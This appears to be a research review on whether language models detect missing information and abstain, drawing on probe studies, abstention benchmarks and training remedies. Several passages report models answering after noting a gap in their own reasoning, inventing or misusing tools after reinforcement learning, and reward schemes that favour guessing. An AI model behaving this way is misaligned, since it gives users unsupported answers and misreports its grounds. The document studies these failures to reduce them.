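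Researchers have traced how this recognition affects whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, answers a question. A group of internal features that represent "can't answer" is active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. Unfamiliar names strengthen these features, while familiar names suppress them. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, because his name suppresses the "can't answer" features. When asked the same question about an unknown Michael Batkin, it replies that it has no record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

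The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the known-name features were active, though less strongly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline. This is a failure of detection, because the model treats a familiar name as a sign that it has the requested fact. This account is probably incomplete, since activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and many of the interventions had to be very strong. The examples also involved no documents, so they do not show whether a well-known name makes a model miss a gap in a text it has been given.

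### Confidence in an answer is a different signal

Many systems decide when to abstain by measuring the model's confidence in its answer, for instance from the probabilities of the tokens it wrote. Wagner tested whether this confidence can be used to identify unanswerable questions. He sorted questions from SelfAware into those a model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly although an answer existed, and those with no definite answer. He then trained equally simple classifiers on output confidence and on internal activations to predict either correctness or answerability.

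| Classifier trained on | Predicting correctness | Predicting answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Internal activations | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

The figures are AUROCs over five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Confidence was a fair predictor of whether an answer was correct but a poor predictor of whether the question could be answered. In Gemma 2 2B, average confidence on a standardised scale was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold would treat wrong answers and unanswerable questions almost alike. A threshold high enough to reject most unanswerable questions would also reject many correct answers.

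When Wagner retrained the probe without any wrongly answered questions, it still grouped them with the correctly answered ones, so it was not doing so just because both had been labeled "answerable" in training. In some cases, asking a model whether it could answer correctly worked better than using token probabilities. Asking gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than 0.66 for the Qwen models.

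### How much of the signal is wording

Much of the near-perfect probe score on SelfAware comes from the wording of its questions. To check whether the probe detects anything besides wording, Wagner tested Gemma 2 2B on ordinary factual questions about real and invented countries. The probe trained on SelfAware separated the real countries from the invented ones with an AUROC of 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Some of the signal therefore carries over to questions with completely different vocabulary, but much of it is lost.

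False premises in real questions are harder to detect. On CREPE, a collection of questions posted on Reddit, output confidence was near chance, at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the model to check the premise gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth, which labeled nearly every question sound. The internal signal was better, with the difference between average activations reaching 0.74 to 0.78. At that level, a detector still either misses many false premises or challenges many sound questions. Lavi and colleagues also found CREPE harder than SelfAware. Their directions from passage-based questions, with recalibrated thresholds, had F1 scores of 59% to 62% on CREPE and 71% to 79% on SelfAware.

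The best evidence that the probes detect more than wording comes from matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. Kamiński and colleagues tested six open models on two sets of such pairs. One set consists of maths problems and minimally edited unanswerable copies. In the other, each question appears once with the paragraphs it needs and once with an essential paragraph replaced by a similar one that lacks the fact. A classifier based on word counts scored 0.24 and 0.48 on these sets, no better than guessing, while the probes beat it by at least 0.44. To separate the pairs, a model has to represent how the question relates to the information supplied, which word counts cannot capture.

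Probes also transferred between datasets with the same kind of gap. Probes trained on one set of maths problems scored 0.77 to 0.97 on the other, and those trained on one set of passage-based questions scored 0.77 to 0.90 on the other. Transfer between maths problems and passage-based questions ranged from excellent to worse than chance, depending on the model and the layer. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer scored near chance on the matched maths problems.

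Kamiński and colleagues consider it unresolved whether models represent unknowable answers separately from missing premises. When they removed the part of the activations that word counts could predict, transfer to maths rose above 0.65 in three of the six models. Other reasonable choices of layer, dataset or coordinates also removed the apparent separation in some models.

### Using the signal in a conversation

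In a conversation, a user may supply the details of a task over several messages, and the model has to recognise when it has enough. Probes trained on single questions indicated too early that the information was sufficient in 74% to 98% of conversations, usually by one or two messages. Probes trained on conversations scored about 0.93, but a message's position relative to the length of the conversation predicted the label equally well.

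Kamiński and colleagues then let such a probe decide when the model should ask a clarifying question. If the probe estimated a more than 50% chance that information was missing, an added instruction made the model ask about the most important missing detail. A simulated user replied with the matching detail from a script. For comparison, they also triggered questions based on the true labels or at random moments, and tested a prompt that, before the final answer, restated everything the user had said.

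| Share of tasks completed | Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-4.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B | Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replies | 76.4% | 59.8% | 50.6% | 81.1% |
| Questions triggered by the probe | 69.3% | 68.1% | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Questions triggered by the true labels | 72.1% | 68.1% | 66.0% | 86.1% |
| Questions at random moments | 51.0% | 53.7% | 30.0% | 58.4% |
| Restating the user's messages | 83.7% | 82.5% | 63.1% | 85.6% |

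Between 74% and 88% of the probe's questions came when information was missing, compared with 54% to 58% for randomly timed questions. Yet the probe clearly improved on ordinary replies in only two of the four models, and it made Qwen worse. Perfect detection would have added at most 8 points, so most of the remaining difficulty was in how the models used the user's answer. Answering early also did little harm here, because the models usually revised their answers when they got more details. An agent that acts on an early answer, for instance by sending a payment, would not have the chance to revise it first.

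On single questions, the probe improved on ordinary replies by 15 to 21 points but did 5 to 9 points worse than a one-line instruction to abstain, largely because of its threshold. In the two models checked for this, the trigger fired on at least 94% of maths problems and on none of the questions in one passage-based collection, although it usually ranked questions within a collection better than chance. A developer could not have predicted this from the AUROC.

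### Noticing what is not there

The probe studies mostly involve questions that depend on one missing fact. Detection gets harder when the model must notice an omission from a longer text. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models an original document and an edited copy and asked what was missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) recounts that models found insertions with F1 scores of 86% to 99.5%, but their scores dropped by an average of 56.9% on omissions. Omissions were harder to detect when there were fewer of them.

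This may be because attention matches tokens against other tokens in the input, and deleted text leaves no token to match. Consistent with this, *AbsenceBench* found that putting a placeholder at each gap substantially improved performance. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, but the asymmetry persists in more realistic work. In one case in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a model grading whole clinical notes passed a version from which the researchers had removed a critical examination finding. Checking the facts one by one revealed the omission.

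Models can also detect that information is missing without knowing what information they need. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) gave models logic problems with missing facts and asked how many more facts they needed. The models answered "none" for only 0.6% of the problems, but they underestimated the number and often could not identify the right facts. *QuestBench* (2025) found that models also struggled to identify a single missing fact, even when they could solve the complete problem. A model might therefore be right to abstain but still ask for the wrong information.

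The hardest test of whether models detect missing information uses puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle gives sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver must work out the rules and translate new sentences. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted one example from each of 53 puzzles. They looked for an example containing a word that appeared nowhere else and that at least one question required, and found one in 46 of the puzzles. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and two questions depend on it. They also made a second version of each puzzle by deleting an example at random.

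Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 were told to use only the examples and to write "N/A" if these were insufficient. Across the 106 altered puzzles, deletions caused GPT-5.4 to abstain zero times, Gemini twice and Claude 21 times. But Claude abstained about as often after random deletions as after the targeted ones, so it was not responding specifically to the targeted deletions.

The researchers then gave each model the original puzzle, its answer key and the damaged version, and asked whether the original answers could still be worked out. Even then, Gemini recognised 33 of the 46 damaged puzzles as unsolvable, while Claude recognised 28 and GPT-5.4 recognised 23. Gemini wrongly called one of the seven undamaged puzzles unsolvable, and the other models made no such errors. A failure to follow instructions cannot easily explain the missed puzzles, because the models only had to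 judge whether information was missing.

Some of the misses may be correct judgements, because a solver can sometimes reconstruct a deleted word from related forms, and the test for damage compares only whole words. The models may also remember published puzzles. On 21 altered puzzles that Gemini had judged unsolvable, it scored at least as well as on the originals, and on the Cherokee puzzle its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90. The puzzles therefore show a real limit on detection, but the models' exact failure rate is uncertain.

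### Where detection is present, weak or absent

| Kind of missing information | Detection | Main reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity or condition in a maths problem | Present | Probes separate matched pairs that word counts cannot, even before the model starts to reason |
| A fact that the supplied passage should contain | Present for short passages | The signal carries over between collections, though thresholds do not |
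| A fact the model never learned | Present but unreliable | Familiarity with a name can suppress abstention when the fact itself is unknown |
| An answer that nobody knows | Uncertain | Probe scores are very high, but wording accounts for much of them |
| A true premise in an ordinary user's question | Weak | Internal signals reach 0.69 to 0.78, and output confidence is near chance |
| Details the user has not yet given in a conversation | Uncertain | Probes do no better than classifiers that use the user's words |
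| One necessary item from a larger set | Often absent | Models miss many omissions even when they can compare the damaged version with the original |

Nearly all the probe results come from open models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, because outside researchers cannot read the activations of the leading companies' models. Larger models may be better at detecting missing information, but the puzzle results, which come from commercial models, suggest that larger and more capable models still have difficulty with omissions.

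## When a model notices the gap and answers anyway

After a model detects that information is missing, it must still abstain from answering. Researchers can observe part of this second stage in reasoning models, because a model may note a missing fact in its trace and then ignore it in the final answer. Gu and colleagues judged detection and final abstention separately for each response, so their results show roughly how many failures come before detection and how many after it.

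### Separate rates for detection and abstention

Their unanswerable questions included maths problems with a premise removed, from *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025). In that paper's examples, ordinary models soon pointed out the missing premise, while reasoning models wrote very long responses and answered anyway. The other questions came from four parts of AbstentionBench, covering history, maths, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. The two models tested were DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, called DeepSeek and Qwen below.

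The results use three measures, all calculated on unanswerable questions:

- The detection rate (DR) is the share of responses whose reasoning recognises that information is missing.
- The overall abstention rate (OAR) is the share of responses whose final answer abstains.
- Abstention at detection (A@D) is the share of detecting responses that go on to abstain.

Gu and colleagues report A@D as OAR ÷ DR. This shortcut works only if every response that abstains also recognises the gap. Annotators checked 200 abstentions, and all of them did. A language model made the judgements for both rates, and it agreed with human labels about 96% of the time. But its instructions for judging detection stated that the question lacked necessary information, which may have made it more likely to count a vague doubt as detection.

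### Before or after detection

DeepSeek had a DR of 45.3% and an OAR of 18.6%, so it abstained in 41% of the cases where it detected the gap (A@D). Qwen's DR was 52.9% and its OAR 21.1%, for an A@D of 40%. Both models therefore answered most of the questions they had recognised as incomplete. Subtracting OAR from DR shows that this problem, which Gu and colleagues concentrate on, accounts for a minority of the failures.

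| Share of unanswerable questions | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No detection (100 − DR) | 54.7% | 47.1% |
| Detection without abstention (DR − OAR) | 26.7% | 31.8% |
| All failures (100 − OAR) | 81.4% | 78.9% |
| Failures with no detection | 67% | 60% |

In about two thirds of DeepSeek's failures, the model did not detect the gap at all. If both models had abstained on every gap they detected, their abstention rates would have reached only 45.3% and 52.9%.

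These figures are based on what the models wrote, and a model may detect a gap without mentioning it in its trace. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, could distinguish impossible maths and code questions from answerable ones using the models' activations before the reply began, even though the models often answered the impossible ones. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also warns against assuming that a trace shows, step by step, when the model formed its answer. Some of the 54.7% may therefore be cases of silent detection. Conversely, some of the doubts counted as detection could be habitual.

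A later paper, *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), tested a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on 404 unanswerable questions. The model recognised the problem in its traces for 316 of them (78%), but answered 135 of those anyway. It failed to abstain on about 214 questions in all, so at least 63% of its failures came after it had recognised the problem, the opposite of the pattern in the earlier experiment.

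A more lenient judge is unlikely to explain the difference, because the judge in the later experiment read the trace without the final answer and did not count hesitation alone as recognition. The choice of questions may matter more. Both experiments used parts of AbstentionBench and maths problems with missing premises, but only the earlier one included the medical questions, on which some models almost never abstain. The share of failures that follow detection therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of question, and neither 33% nor 63% is a general estimate.

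### Three ways to raise abstention

Gu and colleagues compared three remedies. The simplest was a prompt telling the model to check first whether it had all the necessary information. If it did not, it was to state what was missing. Otherwise, it was to answer in as few tokens as possible.

The second was plain reinforcement learning on a mixture of complete and incomplete problems. In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model earned a point for correctly answering a complete problem or abstaining on an incomplete one, and lost a point for abstaining on a complete problem.

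The third remedy, Judge-Then-Solve, trains the model to commit to a verdict before it starts solving. Each trace opens with a block in three parts:

1. A "contextual audit" lists what the question gives and what it asks for.
2. An "integrity check" considers whether the given information is enough.
3. A conclusion declares the question answerable or unanswerable.

In one example, the problem is to find how many slices of a pizza remain after Jenny gives a third of it to Bill and a quarter to Mark, then eats two slices herself. The audit lists these amounts, and the integrity check finds that the total number of slices is missing. If the verdict is "unanswerable", the model must stop reasoning immediately and explain why it cannot answer. Otherwise, it goes on to solve the problem.

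The models first learned this format from 1,091 examples written by another language model. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, with their own responses scored on four terms. The format term gives a point for a correctly built trace, and the consistency term gives one if the final response matches the verdict. The task term rewards the right choice, but only if the response got both of those points.

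| Question | Response | Format | Consistency | Task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Verdict "unanswerable", abstains | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Incomplete | Verdict "answerable", answers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Incomplete | Verdict "unanswerable", answers anyway | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete | Verdict "answerable", answers correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Complete | Verdict "answerable", answers wrongly | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
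| Complete | Verdict "unanswerable", abstains | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The fourth term adds or subtracts at most 0.1 based on the response's length, and only when the response has failed. It scores shorter responses higher when the model should have abstained, and longer ones higher when it should have solved the problem.

By these totals, a response loses two points for a needless abstention and one point for an unsupported answer. In practice the difference may be smaller, because the training method rescales the scores within each group of eight responses to the same question. If half the group abstains and the other half gives the answer the question calls for, the rescaled scores of the two halves differ by the same amount for complete and incomplete questions. This may be one reason Judge-Then-Solve produced more needless abstentions than the other remedies.

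The next table divides the responses to unanswerable questions into three groups and adds the rate of needless abstention on answerable ones.

| Model and remedy | Not detected | Detected, but answered | Abstained | Needless abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, untrained | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek, check-first prompt | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek, plain reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 12.0% | 52.7% | 0.6% |
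| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 11.3% | 0.2% | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Qwen, untrained | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen, check-first prompt | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen, plain reinforcement learning | 30.6% | 5.8% | 63.6% | 1.0% |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 27.1% | 0.5% | 72.4% | 5.3% |

The prompt worked about as well as plain reinforcement learning, without any training. It mainly improved follow-through, but it also raised detection by 11 points for DeepSeek and 20 for Qwen. DeepSeek abstained at the same rate under both remedies because reinforcement learning produced more detection while the prompt produced better follow-through.

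The paper gives Qwen's detection rate after plain reinforcement learning as 69.4% in one place and 77.8% in another, so the share of questions Qwen answered after detecting the gap is also uncertain. It is 5.8% at the lower detection rate and 14.2% at the higher one.

After Judge-Then-Solve, almost all the remaining failures were cases where the model didn't detect the gap. Qwen detected about as many gaps with the method as with the prompt (72.9% against 72.8%), so the method's whole advantage came from getting Qwen to act on the gaps it detected. DeepSeek improved mainly in detection, from 56.5% with the prompt to 88.7% with the method.

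The format partly explains the near-perfect follow-through. A model that has written "unanswerable" has to stop reasoning, so it can't go on to invent the missing fact. Responses are also shorter, which gives the model fewer chances to voice a doubt and then drop it. DeepSeek's responses to unanswerable questions averaged 2,606 tokens before training and 349 afterwards. Some doubts that would have counted as detection without abstention before training may no longer appear in the trace.

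The verdict block also helped DeepSeek more than Qwen. Gu and colleagues trained versions of both models with the supervised examples and the length term but no verdict block. Adding the block raised DeepSeek's abstention rate from 61.1% to 88.5%, but Qwen's only from 69.2% to 72.4%. The share of answerable questions that Qwen answered fell from 98.4% to 94.7%. They ran each training configuration only once, so chance could account for a difference as small as Qwen's.

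### The cost on answerable questions

Before Judge-Then-Solve training, both models answered every answerable question. Afterward, DeepSeek answered 92.4% and Qwen 94.7%. Reported accuracy also fell, from 91.8% to 86.8% for DeepSeek and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen.

The loss is probably larger than these accuracy figures suggest, because they appear to leave out questions on which the model abstained. One intermediate version of Qwen had 89.0% accuracy while answering only 76.8% of the questions, which would be impossible if accuracy were a share of all questions. If the same method applies throughout, DeepSeek's correct answers per 100 answerable questions fell from about 92 to 80, and Qwen's from about 98 to 88. Gu and colleagues call the trade-off mild, which seems too generous for a system that mostly receives answerable questions. With the check-first prompt, correct answers per 100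 were about 89 for DeepSeek and 93 for Qwen.

Signal detection theory gives another way to compare the remedies, treating needless abstentions as false alarms.

| Model and remedy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, check-first prompt | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| DeepSeek, Judge-Then-Solve | 2.63 | 0.12 |
| Qwen, check-first prompt | 2.66 | 0.93 |
| Qwen, Judge-Then-Solve | 2.21 | 0.51 |

Compared with the prompt, Judge-Then-Solve made both models much more likely to abstain but no better at distinguishing answerable from unanswerable questions. These d′ values are imprecise, because a few responses can greatly change a false-alarm rate near zero. Still, they cast doubt on whether training taught DeepSeek to detect more gaps, since a lower threshold alone could have raised its DR. Measuring DR on complete questions would help settle this.

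A lower threshold may still be worth using. If an unsupported answer could harm a patient, for instance, a developer might accept 7 or 8 needless abstentions per 100 answerable questions to avoid many more unsupported answers. The right choice depends on how often incomplete questions arise and how much harm each kind of error does.

### Training on a single question

If the main fault is that models notice a gap but don't act on it, a small amount of training might correct it. Li and Gu trained Qwen3-4B on one incomplete problem. The task was to find the cost of a 36-minute phone call in which each minute beyond the first 16 costs 20 cents, but the price for the first 16 minutes was missing.

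They used a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. The copy received a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information allowed it and to abstain otherwise, and the model in training received only the problem. The training worked as follows:

1. The model wrote 32 responses to the problem.
2. At each token, the researchers compared its probabilities for the next token with those of the instructed copy, given the same text so far.
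3. They adjusted the model to reduce the average difference, then repeated the process, for ten updates in all.

The quantity they reduced was

loss = average over tokens of KL(model without the instruction ‖ copy with the instruction)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The method needs a model that already abstains more often when instructed to, but it doesn't need correct answers or a label marking the problem as unanswerable.

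On the 404 unanswerable test questions, abstention rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, compared with 74.8% for the instruction alone. The share of recognised gaps that the model answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 15.2% after two updates and 4.5% after ten. The model also recognised the gap in more traces, up from 316 to 356. Most of the roughly 56 remaining failures were again undetected gaps, and the model recognised the gap and answered anyway in only 16.

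The training seems to have worked because the price was missing. When Li and Gu restored the sentence that gave the price and trained on the complete problem, abstention on the test questions stayed at 45.8%. They also trained the model on a short, non-mathematical prompt that asked it to name an option chosen under an unstated rule. Abstention rose to 81.7%, so the model had evidently learned something more general than how to handle telephone charges.

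But this training also lowered the threshold for abstaining. Needless abstention rose to 3.2%, from 0.6% with the instruction alone, and d′ was about 2.9, compared with 3.2 for the instruction. Probes trained on the original model worked about as well on the trained one (average AUROC 0.957 before and 0.955 after). This suggests that the internal signal had hardly changed, and supports the view that training mainly affected how the model used it.

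The same probe result is weaker evidence that models detect the gap in traces that never mention it. The probes used activations from the end of the reasoning, by which point many traces already included a statement that a premise was missing. Their high AUROC may therefore partly reflect those statements, even though only 78% of traces mentioned the gap. A probe score for only the traces that never mentioned it would be better evidence.

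### Continuing after detection

*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* examined how early in a reasoning trace models detect missing information. The researchers used a language model to mark sentences that mentioned missing information. On unanswerable questions, the first such sentence came within about the first quarter of the trace. The models kept reasoning even though their prompt told them to stop as soon as possible if information was missing.

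In a small comparison with people, the 83 participants included in the analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, while the models tended to write longer traces on the unanswerable ones. The participants had seen examples of both kinds beforehand, so they knew to expect unanswerable questions, but the models were given a similar warning in their prompt.

The researchers then designed a reward that penalises reasoning after detection:

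r = 0.5 + 0.5a − 0.5(n − k)/n

Here a is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. If a model first identifies missing information in sentence 10, continues to sentence 40 and then abstains, it scores 0.625, compared with about 0.92 if it stops at sentence 12.

Training with this reward increased abstention in all four models tested and shortened their traces by 44% on average, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 percentage points. A reward for correct responses alone also increased abstention and lowered accuracy by 2 points, but it shortened traces on unanswerable questions only from 1,261 to 1,170 tokens. Models can thus learn to abstain more while writing nearly as much, so long reasoning after noticing that information is missing is not the only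 cause of unsupported answers.

### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

The gap also appears in models that do not write a separate reasoning trace, but researchers have to measure it differently. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 real questions from AmbigQA, each labelled by people as ambiguous or unambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. In one test the models answered the questions, and in another they only judged whether each one was ambiguous.

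| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called unambiguous questions ambiguous | d′ | Asked for clarification on ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.65 | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.55 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.5% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.63 | 2.3% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.19 | 4.9% |

When asked to judge whether questions were ambiguous, GPT-4.1 identified three quarters of the ambiguous ones, but when answering, it asked for clarification on only about two of the 575. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity without showing it. This reasonably explains the difference between the two tests, but the recognition was weak, because GPT-4.1 also called about half of the unambiguous questions ambiguous. GPT-4 seemed far less aware of ambiguity, but it rarely called unambiguous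 questions ambiguous either, so its d′, a measure of how well it told the two kinds of question apart, was only slightly lower.

The experiment also doesn't show that a model noticed the ambiguity while it was answering. Explicitly asking a model to judge a question may make it recognize an ambiguity it would otherwise have missed, much as the check-first prompt raised detection in DeepSeek and Qwen. The models are several generations old, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

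Supplying retrieved passages made the models more accurate, but most of them asked for clarification even less often. Claude-3.5-Sonnet asked about 2.3% of ambiguous questions without the passages and 0.3% with them. When GPT-4o had to judge whether questions were ambiguous, the passages made it less likely to say yes, both for ambiguous questions (62.4%) and for unambiguous ones (35.8%). The models seem to treat relevant text as a sign that a question has a single answer, even when the text doesn't show which meaning the user intended.

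## How training and scoring reward guessing

A model may detect that it lacks information and still answer, because its developers trained and selected it using tests that reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known version of this argument, starting with pretraining, a model's first training on a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out the ones it has not memorised. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that cannot tell valid statements from invalid ones will also produce invalid ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. This holds even if the text contains no errors and includes examples of people saying "I don't know".

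Later training could teach the model to abstain in these cases. The second half of the argument explains why it often doesn't.

### When a guess pays

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so guessing scores better on average whenever p is above zero. The same applies when a model searches for documents and finds nothing useful, since reporting the failure scores zero, the same as inventing a wrong answer.

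A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

| Model's chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 | Better choice with the penalty |
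|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 | Answer |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model gives replies to real user requests a score out of ten. But under its scoring instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors could get a 5 or 6.

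In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later asked four commercial models 4,326 short factual questions. They then added a safeguard in which the model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they disagreed. For GPT-5, the safeguard cut wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When one point was deducted per error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28. The safeguard also lowered the other three models' accuracy but raised their scores under the penalty.

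This experiment shows that accuracy can favour the less reliable system. It doesn't show how much developers' choices depend on these benchmarks, or how much those choices affect whether the models they release abstain. Reinforcement learning offers a more direct test, because the score itself changes the model.

### Training with no reward for abstaining

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition maths problems. In the standard training, every problem had an answer. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned nothing, as in the right-or-wrong tests. But the prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

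After the training, all four models abstained less often on unanswerable questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had abstained on 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems, and this fell to 8%. Shi and colleagues call this loss of abstention the hallucination tax. One test problem described consecutive positive integers on a blackboard without saying where they started. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 of them and calculated an answer. The training accounts for the drop in Qwen's abstention, but the model was already failing to abstain on 70% of the problems beforehand.

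The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only an abstention earned the point.

| Model | Abstention on unanswerable maths | Abstention on SelfAware | Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
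| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

Each pair compares standard training with the mixed training. In three of the models, the mixed training raised abstention by far more than standard training had lowered it, as the incentive argument predicts. The smallest model learned to abstain on maths only when at least 30% of the training problems were unanswerable.

The result on SelfAware is less clear. This test set consists of factual questions with no definite answer. The models had trained only on maths, so Shi and colleagues conclude that they learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all the answerable test questions were maths problems. A model that abstained on nearly every factual question would also score 99% on SelfAware.

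Most accuracy losses were between 0 and 5 percentage points. One model lost 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems, but it had barely learned to abstain, so much of that loss may be chance. When half the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45%.

The reward may have caused some needless abstention because it gave zero for abstaining on an answerable problem, the same as for a wrong answer. Suppose a model estimates a 20% chance that a problem is unanswerable and, because the problem is hard, only a 10% chance of answering it correctly. Abstaining then earns 0.2 points on average and answering earns 0.1, so the model should abstain even though the problem probably has an answer. The training data would have added to this, since a manual check found that about 13% of the altered problems were not properly unanswerable.

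### Stronger reasoning and invented tools

The reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested also abstained less than the models they were made from, but the questions didn't involve tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how tool use changes during reasoning training. Its test has 296 pairs of requests that require a particular tool. In one version the model has no tools, and in the other it has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. In both, the model should say that it can't complete the request. A language model counted the cases in which the tested model invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

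Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on tool-use tasks and tested a saved copy every 100 steps. Its score on the training task rose, but so did the rate at which it invented or misused tools, from 34.8% to 90.2% when it had no tools and from 54.7% to 100% when it had an irrelevant one. Training only on school maths problems, without tools, also raised both rates.

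The training rewarded completed tasks, but another experiment in the paper suggests that this incentive is only part of the explanation. The researchers repeated the tool-use training with the same data and reward, without requiring the model to write out its reasoning before calling a tool.

| Training | Invented or misused tools, none available | Invented or misused tools, irrelevant one available | Score on the training task |
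|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Tool calls without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Written reasoning, then tool calls | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Both training runs used the same reward, but most of the harm appeared only in the run with written reasoning. Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the reasoning step. But the model that reasoned also gained much more on the training task, so it may have learned more thoroughly what earned reward. Comparing the two runs at equal task scores would help separate these explanations.

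The effect was much smaller in some newer models. When Qwen3-8B had no tools available, it invented one in 4.1% of cases with its reasoning mode off and 5.4% with it on, a difference of about four requests. With an irrelevant tool available, the rates were 36.2% and 56.8%. The test's prompts also push models towards using tools. Requests in the no-tool version name the tool the user wants, and the system prompt for reasoning models in the irrelevant-tool version tells them to think and then call a function.

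Telling the trained model not to use tools that the prompt didn't provide lowered its hallucination rate when no tools were available only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the score on the original task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. The score fell even though the pairs included cases where the model should use an available tool, which were meant to prevent excessive caution.

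### Rewards that make abstaining worthwhile

The simplest remedy is to use the penalty in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for an error, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ), or 50% when λ = 1. Changing the threshold requires retraining with a different penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) addresses this by training models to follow whatever target is stated in the prompt.

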